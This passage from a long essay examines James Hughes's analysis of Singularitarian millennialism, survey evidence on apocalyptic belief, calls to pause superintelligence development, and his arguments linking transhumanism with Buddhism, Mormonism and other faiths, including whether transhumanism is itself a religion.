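Other critics have been less careful. An essay from the Social Science Research Council, published in February 2026, compares the fear of superintelligence with Wikipedia's list of more than 200 dates on which people expected an apocalypse. It also describes current AI models as roughly as smart as people with PhDs. Earlier prophets had no comparable evidence that what they expected was coming, so we can learn very little about this forecast from their failures.

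Hughes was also not a neutral observer by 2012. That year he wrote that libertarians and Singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association and had pushed out the left, his own side.

### Whether the categories fit too easily

On a single page in 2007, Hughes described Singularitarians as both premillennial and postmillennial. In his account, many of them thought the great change would come regardless of politics, as premillennialists do. But they resembled postmillennialists in expecting it at the height of human progress rather than after a time of suffering, and some thought people would have to work hard to bring it about.

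Christian premillennialists believe in both a fixed schedule and a period of decline. Kurzweil holds only one of these beliefs, so readers can't infer his other beliefs from the label "premillennial." CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a dictionary of millenarian movements, suggests instead that optimism about technology could count as postmillennialism, since people would create the golden age by gradual effort.

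Geraci groups Kurzweil and Moravec under the name "Apocalyptic AI", a category that requires several specific beliefs at once. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a pure one, where they would live in glorified bodies. In Geraci's reading, Moravec and Kurzweil also feel trapped, but in slow, mortal bodies, and they expect a new world to arrive soon in cyberspace, where they would live forever as software. Some writers fit the category only in part. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

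Geraci also disagrees with Hughes about the pattern's origin. Hughes thinks the millennial impulse exists in every culture, whereas Geraci attributes Apocalyptic AI to the influence of Judaism and Christianity in the West. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto allows that objects can have a spirit and people have welcomed robots into ordinary life without expecting them to replace the world. If the impulse were universal, one would expect Japanese roboticists to have produced something similar.

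A more general weakness of Hughes's scheme is that it has a category for almost any dramatic expectation about AI. He can call people utopian if they think the technology will inevitably make life wonderful, apocalyptic if they expect it to kill everyone, and messianic if they are researchers who think their own team can make the difference. Only people who expect little to happen fall outside the scheme, and they could be the ones who are wrong.

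### Apocalyptic belief and political action

Psychologists can test whether people who expect the end of the world really do neglect to prevent disasters. Matthew Billet and three colleagues came close to doing so in a study in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They began with six pilot studies in Canada and the United States, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and used them to develop a questionnaire with five scales:

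- how soon the end will come
- how far human beings will cause it
- how far God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the respondent personally has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

For the main survey, they recruited 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people without a religion. Each participant filled in the questionnaire and then read about one of five randomly assigned kinds of global risk. The technological kind included unregulated AI. Participants rated the risk's severity, how much harm from it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

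Nearly a third of them expected the world to end in their lifetime. An Ipsos poll that Hughes cited in 2012 had put the American figure at 22 per cent, but Billet's team had chosen its sample for religious variety, so the difference may not reflect a real change. Participants who thought the end was near, or that human beings would cause it, saw the risks as more serious. Those who thought the end was near were also more likely to support extreme measures, while those who expected a divine cause were less likely to. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports the same contrast. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also showed more support for extreme action, which puzzled the researchers.

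These results support Hughes on fatalism, since people who left the end of the world to God were less willing to prevent it. But they count against any general claim that expecting an imminent end makes people passive. The study can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes, and it didn't single out Singularitarians, so it is a limited test of his ideas. Its measure of action also included support for martial law, which Hughes would count as a symptom of the problem he described rather than healthy political engagement, because he feared that millennialists would accept authoritarian shortcuts.

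People who expect superintelligence soon have also taken political action. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. That month, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that six months was too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. The later statement that Mowshowitz discusses calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

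Hughes wrote in 2007 that Singularitarians considered any hope of regulating a superintelligence absurd. That is plainly untrue of the people behind these appeals, including Yudkowsky, Hughes's main example. The claim may have been truer then, when the institute hoped to solve the problem by writing the software itself. By 2012 Hughes was writing that concern about catastrophe, including Bostrom's work on human extinction, had forced many transhumanists to take regulation and security policy seriously.

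### The forecast of violence

Hughes ended his 2008 chapter by warning that millennialists who blame particular scientists or companies for the catastrophe they expect may attack them. In 2012 he wrote that violent confrontation over transhumanism was becoming more likely. He cited as a precedent Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to stop genetic engineering along with the rest of industrial society. Kaczynski mailed or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1996 and killed three people. By 2012 a loose alliance of anarchists had claimed responsibility for shooting a nuclear executive in Italy and trying to bomb nanotechnology laboratories in Mexico and Switzerland. The group's manifesto named the Singularity Institute among its targets.

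Hughes expected other attackers to come from Christian and secular apocalyptic groups that already had guns and close-knit communities. Some Christian writers were teaching that Satan would use transhumanist technology to breed demons. Hughes was puzzled that Singularitarians, who feared the end of humanity, had done so little about it themselves. He suggested that most were men who had not grown up with guns, saw the computer as their tool for changing things, and rarely lived near people who agreed with them.

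One later case fits his explanation badly. In 2025, American news reports linked six deaths to the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the community around Yudkowsky. Several members had lived together in California, and some carried guns. But the dead included a landlord and a US Border Patrol agent, and no AI researchers, so the case doesn't confirm the forecast either. Hughes gave no date or number of attacks, so it is hard to say what would prove the forecast wrong. His 2008 advice was more useful than the forecast. He wanted critics to regulate whole fields of technology instead of singling out individual scientists, which would also give potential attackers fewer people to blame.

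### Hughes's recent views on AI

Hughes still directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and is an associate provost at the University of Massachusetts Boston, according to Closer To Truth's *James Hughes on AI, Consciousness, Buddhism, Posthuman Futures*. Lately he has defended futurism against critics on the left. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a set of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. Hughes had thought Torres's earlier doubts about progress necessary. The first three letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism and Singularitarianism, according to Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the label in the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" and criticized it on the Bungacast podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The acronym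 combines groups that Hughes had spent years distinguishing, including the Singularitarians he had called messianic and his own left-wing allies.

Hughes does take existential risk (the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse) seriously. In a conversation with entrepreneur David Orban, he discussed how AI might affect employment and how workers could organize in response. Orban writes that they also talked about the need for stronger transnational institutions to deal with existential risks.

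## Buddhism, other faiths and whether transhumanism is itself a religion

Hughes doesn't think transhumanists alone can make enhancement safe and available to the whole world. In his 2007 paper on religion, he wrote that they would need a broad coalition that included sympathetic believers, and he tried to show that such believers already had reasons to join. He claims that some elements of transhumanism are compatible with some interpretation of every world faith. The claim is nearly impossible to refute in that form, because the large religions contain so many interpretations. His specific arguments are more interesting, though some are better than others.

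### Four arguments for compatibility

Hughes covers four subjects: the soul and the body, the reasons for suffering, virtue and salvation, and the last things.

Many Christians think God gives every human an immaterial soul, which no machine could have. Most transhumanists think the mind is a product of the brain and that a machine could have one too. To reconcile these views, Hughes cites the theologian Ted Peters, who argues that the popular idea of the soul isn't in the Bible. In Genesis God makes man out of dirt and breath, and Paul expects the body to rise. Peters thinks of the soul largely as a person's relationship with God. Hughes infers that a self-aware machine might have such a relationship, and points out that Christians who believe in angels already respect one kind of non-human mind. This argument will persuade only Christians who are willing to give up the immaterial soul.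 Peters himself complained that transhumanists want to preserve a person's reason and little else, a charge Hughes denies.

A common explanation for why a good God allows evil is that he gave people free will. The transhumanist philosopher Mark Walker argues that free will leads to evil only because people are finite, so they have a duty to outgrow their limits and become gods. He notes that Christians call themselves God's children rather than his pets, and parents expect children to grow up. But a cruel man who became cleverer and lived for a thousand years could do far more harm than he does now. Walker wants people to improve their morals along with their minds, so his argument depends on whether technology can make people morally better.

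Hughes thinks technology can make people more virtuous. Genes influence how friendly and trusting people are, and he expects drugs and gene therapy to strengthen such traits and to weaken anger and addiction. Christopher Hook had objected in *Christianity Today* that human problems come from sin, which technology cannot correct. Hughes replies by citing the Baptist theologian Albert Mohler, who wrote in 2007 that he would support a prenatal treatment for homosexuality if anyone developed one. Hughes asks why Christians who may correct one supposedly sinful disposition before birth should not also correct greed and anger. The question is a fair one to put to Mohler, but it also exposes a danger in moral enhancement, since somebody has to decide which dispositions are sinful. Hughes acknowledged this danger in his 2012 talk to Mormon transhumanists, *The Compatibility of Religion and Transhumanism*,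 where he used Mohler's proposal to illustrate the "dark side" of moral enhancement.

On eschatology, Hughes borrows an argument from Bostrom that needs no religious premises. A civilization with enormous computing power could simulate whole universes in such detail that the people inside would not notice. If such civilizations ran many simulations, simulated universes would far outnumber original ones, and we would probably be living in a simulation. Our universe would then have a creator, so a materialist would have arrived at something like theism. Hughes admits that this creator need not be single, kind or even aware of us, so the argument doesn't establish most of what believers worship.

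### How many transhumanists are religious

More than 1,100 members answered the World Transhumanist Association's surveys of 2004 and 2005. In the 2005 results, 62 per cent described themselves as secular and 24 per cent as religious or spiritual, while 14 per cent fitted neither group. Hughes later reported that in the 2007 survey about two-thirds were secular and a third were religious or spiritual, including 8 per cent who were Christian and 4 per cent who were Buddhist. Both shares seem to have grown, but the people who fitted neither group have almost disappeared from the later figures, so part of the increase may come from how Hughes sorted the answers.

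More than nine in ten members in 2007 also expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Since a third of members were religious or spiritual, at least two-thirds of that group must have agreed, so most religious transhumanists already held a rather humanist kind of faith. The surveys are good evidence that transhumanism appeals to some liberal believers, but they provide much less evidence about orthodox ones.

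Hughes cites a pilot survey by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, in which only about a hundred of the 430 respondents were transhumanists. A third of the atheists and agnostics approved of the idea of uploading, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of firm believers in God. Hughes says the differences between religious and secular people in this survey were "not dramatic", but this understates the gap on uploading, which the unbelievers were roughly one and a half to three times as likely to support.

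Surveys also can't show whether two sets of beliefs are consistent, because people can hold beliefs that contradict each other. Looking at a group that has worked out how its religion and its transhumanism fit together helps answer that question.

### The Mormon Transhumanist Association

Mormon transhumanists incorporated their association in Utah in 2006. It was the World Transhumanist Association's first religious affiliate, according to the historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012). Transhumanism was unusually easy for Mormons to adopt because they already believed that people can become gods and continue to progress after death.

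In a document from 2006, which Hughes quotes at length, the association lists four parallels between Mormon teaching and transhumanism:

- Great and unexpected change is close, whether people call it the Millennium or the Singularity.
- Minds and bodies may change in many different ways, through transfiguration or through technology.
- These changes may extend life indefinitely.
- Human work may help to bring them about.

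The last parallel is the most important. Most Christians believe that only God can raise the dead. The association suggests that resurrection may be an ordinance, a religious rite that people perform for one another, and compares this with the work of scientists. On that view, a researcher trying to defeat ageing is doing a job that God has left to human beings rather than competing with him.

The first parallel ought to worry Hughes more than it seems to. He had warned that expecting an imminent transformation distorts people's judgment, yet his best example of a combined faith puts that expectation first on its list. To its credit, the association also tells members in the same passage to study and reduce the risks, so it does not encourage them to wait passively.

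Hughes calls the Mormon transhumanists the best organized and most successful of the groups that mix transhumanism with religious millennialism. But he doubts that religious transhumanists can do much to calm hostile believers, who usually find them too unorthodox to be convincing. In 2012 he joked to the Mormon group that he was "still waiting for the church to find out about you guys".

### What Hughes takes from Buddhism

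Hughes grew up as a Unitarian, in a church that welcomed religious sceptics, and became a Buddhist at about 16. In 1983 he went to Sri Lanka to work for a Buddhist land-reform movement, and civil war broke out five days after he arrived. He recalls in Buddhistdoor Global's *The Techno-Optimist* that he became a monk for a time at his hosts' invitation, but grew disillusioned with the part monks were playing in the conflict. He wrote papers criticising it and left the country a day before the authorities were due to arrest him.

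Hughes first joined a group of Tibetan Buddhists but later left that tradition because too many of its followers took the supernatural literally. In his 2012 talk, he gave the example of teachers who claimed that the Buddha had flown to Tibet and hidden teachings in the mountains for them to find. He still likes to think in Buddhist terms but doesn't think this requires believing in reincarnation. Richard Eskow, who interviewed him for the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle*, reports that Hughes calls himself an "agnostic Buddhist".

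Buddhists do not believe that anyone created or designed the universe. Their gods live for aeons but are subject to cause and effect like everyone else, and Hughes describes the Buddhist goal as surpassing them. Buddhists therefore have little reason to object to enhancement as spoiling a creator's plan or offending the gods. Hughes connects this with public opinion in Asia, citing a 1993 survey in which more than half the respondents in India and Thailand supported gene therapy to improve people's bodies, minds or morals. Religion may partly explain this, but those countries differ from the West in many other ways. Hughes also cites the Dalai Lama's opinion that a machine could house human consciousness, though Hughes told Eskow he thought it was an offhand remark.

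Hughes's own thinking relies most on *anatta*, the teaching that nobody has a permanent self. Critics of enhancement worry that a person on mood-altering drugs is no longer authentic, but some patients with severe depression say they become their true selves only when they take the drug. Hughes told Eskow that a Buddhist would be glad for them but would add that "you're not your 'true self' either time".

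The same teaching causes trouble for transhumanists. Many of them think of the self as a pattern of information, which is why they expect it to survive uploading. The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that radical enhancement would change the pattern so much that it would destroy the self, so anyone who wants it is in effect suicidal. Buddhism gives Hughes a good answer, because if there is no lasting self, enhancement cannot destroy it. But this also rules out living forever, a hope that draws many people to transhumanism. Hughes accepts that consequence and says that people who want to be immortal may not understand what they are.

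Hughes still wants a much longer life. When Eskow suggested that this was greedy, Hughes replied that someone committed to helping others could go on helping them for another hundred years. In his 2012 talk he said that accepting death doesn't oblige a Buddhist to stand still in front of a bus, and that the Buddha's monks carried medicine. He also conceded that no painkiller will cure *dukkha*, the unease of existing at all, which is the suffering Buddhists hope to escape. If he is right, even a completely successful transhumanist programme would leave the main Buddhist problem unsolved.

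### The prophecy of Maitreya

Buddhism also has a prophecy that sounds transhumanist. *The Lion Roar of the Wheel-Turning Monarch*, a Buddhist scripture, foretells the coming of the next Buddha, Maitreya. In Hughes's version, a seven-day war nearly destroys humanity, and plague and famine follow. The survivors unite in peace, and after many generations their descendants live for 80,000 years and first marry at 500. Trees at the city gates bear clothes, jewels and other wealth. Maitreya is born into this world, leaves home at the age of 8,000 in a flying palace, and brings enlightenment to people everywhere.

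Hughes points to the long lives, wish-granting trees and superintelligent saviour in a Buddhist prophecy. He thinks believers may find the parallels with transhumanism exciting and build a new kind of spirituality on them, but he doesn't present the prophecy as evidence about the future.

The parallels are looser than they look. In the scripture, lives grow longer because people give up killing, stealing and other wrongs, not because anyone invents a treatment for ageing. Maitreya's age also ends and the cycle starts again, which a transhumanist who expects open-ended progress would have to leave out. The Buddhism that looks most transhumanist is also not the kind Hughes practises, because his comparison relies on the sort of supernatural story that drove him away from Tibetan Buddhism.

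### The Cyborg Buddha project and "push-button Zen"

In 2007 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies launched its Cyborg Buddha project, which Hughes led with two of the institute's board members, one of them a Zen priest. Eskow quotes its mission as promoting discussion of how neuroscience and new neurotechnologies will affect happiness, spirituality, moral behaviour and the exploration of meditative states. Hughes went further, telling the Mormon transhumanists that he wanted people to combine such technologies with their spiritual practice to become the people "we've always wanted to be". He considers meditation and self-discipline crude tools by comparison.

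Hughes compares this effort to the Pure Lands of Chinese and Japanese Buddhism, paradises where people have peace, plenty and long lives, but only so that they can progress faster towards enlightenment. The comparison is good because it gives Buddhists a reason other than pleasure to want enhancement.

In his 2007 paper, Hughes called the complaint about "push-button Zen", that nobody can reach enlightenment by pressing a button, cogent. He wrote that a person who has meditated for twenty years will get different benefits from an experience of oneness than someone who gets it from a brain implant, and that years of talking and sitting with fellow seekers can't be reduced to a passing state of mind. He thought some people would still prefer the slow way, just as people climb mountains they could reach by helicopter. But he expected spiritual seekers to mix old and new methods, as many climbers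 do when they carry a GPS device and a phone.

Hughes was blunter with Eskow. Magnetic stimulation of the brain can briefly suppress people's sense of where their body is, which gives them a pleasant feeling of unity with their surroundings. "It's not enlightenment," Hughes said, because it doesn't change people's moral behaviour or help them get on with their children.

In *If you see a cyborg in the road, kill the Buddha* (2014), Woody Evans, a librarian at the University of Texas at Arlington, makes the Zen case against transhumanist Buddhism. The paper appeared in a journal that Hughes's institute runs. Evans argues that Zen practitioners generally try to become fully present and human, whereas transhumanists want to become posthuman. He also warns transhumanist Buddhists not to confuse a moment of enlightenment with a permanent escape from the human condition through technology.

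Hughes had granted most of that warning seven years earlier. Evans's other point is harder for him to answer. Someone who wants to be fully present in an ordinary life may have no use for extra centuries or a faster mind, and might even find them distracting. Hughes can reply that better attention would help anyone meditate, but that justifies only modest enhancement. His claim that Buddhism is especially compatible with transhumanism is therefore more convincing for Pure Land Buddhists than for followers of Zen.

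### Whether transhumanism is a religion

None of this would matter much if transhumanism were already a religion. The Betterhumans reviewer implied that it is one by calling Hughes an evangelist, but never defined religion. The reviewer also joked that transhumanists "don't even have to pray", conceding that they lack something most religions have.

Tirosh-Samuelson is much more careful. She says the answer depends on the definition of religion, and lists features scholars commonly look for, including supernatural beings, ritual, prayer, a moral code, a comprehensive worldview and a group that promotes it. Transhumanists have a worldview and a movement, and many share moral ideals, but most have no gods and don't pray. She predicts they will eventually develop rituals. Even so, she concludes that "by all measures" transhumanism functions as a religion, because it gives people meaning, a hope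 of transcendence, authoritative texts and leaders, and a story about where history is going.

Plenty of political movements do the same. Communism had its texts, its leaders and its final stage of history, and Tirosh-Samuelson herself compares it with Julian Huxley's "religion without revelation". A definition that covers both can't distinguish a religion from a very ambitious ideology, though it may be useful for studying what people get out of a movement. She also divides transhumanism into a "straightforwardly secular" strand, concerned with enhancement in the present, and a strand full of religious themes, concerned with future immortality in cyberspace. If that division is right, her verdict applies to only part of the movement.

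She is also mistaken about Hughes. In his 2007 paper, he invites believers to bring transhumanist ideas into the religions they already have, but she cites it as evidence that he called on transhumanists to regard transhumanism as a religion. Another transhumanist, Gregory Jordan, had argued in 2006 that the movement should define itself as a religion.

The most recent attempt, by Horváth and Lovász, uses William James's definition of religion as personal experience. James thought mystical experiences were the core of religion. He said they are hard to put into words, seem to reveal a deep truth, don't last long, and make the person feel in the grip of a higher power. He also judged them by their effects on people's lives rather than by their causes, so an experience from a drug or a headset could count. Horváth and Lovász conclude that transhumanism "can function as a religion" to the extent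 that it produces experiences of this kind.

Horváth and Lovász's conclusion is conditional, and they offer little evidence that transhumanism meets the condition. Their main example is a Mormon transhumanist who remembers complications in childbirth and her gratitude to the machines that saved her and her son. They find all of James's marks in such experiences, but she seems to have had no trouble putting hers into words. She also already had a religion, so her account can't show that transhumanism supplied the religious part. A better test would be to look for such experiences among atheist transhumanists, and Horváth and Lovász do call for more research of this sort.

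They also report the opposite view. The philosopher Boris Rähme thinks a religion requires a commitment to supernatural beings or to impersonal processes with a moral purpose. Since most transhumanist writing contains neither, he classes transhumanism as a secular ideology. More and Bostrom rely on a similar definition when they deny that transhumanism is a religion. The two sides disagree largely because they define "religion" differently.

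Under Tirosh-Samuelson's definition of religion, a Christian could belong to two religions at once, because a movement can give people meaning without requiring them to give up their God. Calling transhumanism a religion in this sense therefore gives Christians no reason to avoid it.

### Two meanings of transhumanism

Hughes's best answer to these critics is a distinction he drew in a 2012 talk, and credited to Max More, between thin transhumanism and capital-T Transhumanism, an Enlightenment ideology. Thin transhumanism is the wish to transform human beings. People of any faith can share it, and it isn't a religion because it doesn't explain how to live or why the world exists. Hughes thinks the ideology suits only believers, such as liberal Christians and rationalist Buddhists, who will set aside some of their literal beliefs.

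Hughes's earlier survey work shows how a religious believer could count as a transhumanist. He chose the ten statements on which transhumanists most agreed and suggested that anyone who accepted half of them was probably a transhumanist. This test identified 96 per cent of the transhumanists in the survey. Only two of the statements put human effort or responsibility above divine action or revelation, so a person could reject both and still pass easily.

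The distinction clarifies Hughes's case for compatibility but also narrows it. Nearly any religion can accept the thin version of transhumanism, but that means little more than accepting certain technologies. Critics usually have the fuller version in mind, which has enough of a worldview to meet Tirosh-Samuelson's definition of religion, though not Rähme's.

Hughes made a related complaint in 2023, when he and Eli Sennesh replied to the critics who use the label TESCREAL. Besides the three movements at the start of the acronym, it covers cosmism (roughly, the hope of spreading through and transforming the universe), rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters enormously). Hughes and Sennesh share some of the critics' objections to the movements and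 to the Silicon Valley elites who promote them. But they think treating these philosophies as one reactionary bundle amounts to a conspiracy theory, and they want the left to develop its own futurism.

The term "conspiracy theory" is too strong, because the movements do overlap. Bostrom co-founded the transhumanist association and wrote much of the early work on human extinction that longtermists rely on. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger case when they object to judging a whole movement by the beliefs of some of its members. Most Singularitarians expect the Singularity by 2050, but Hughes reported in 2012 that only a minority of transhumanists agreed.
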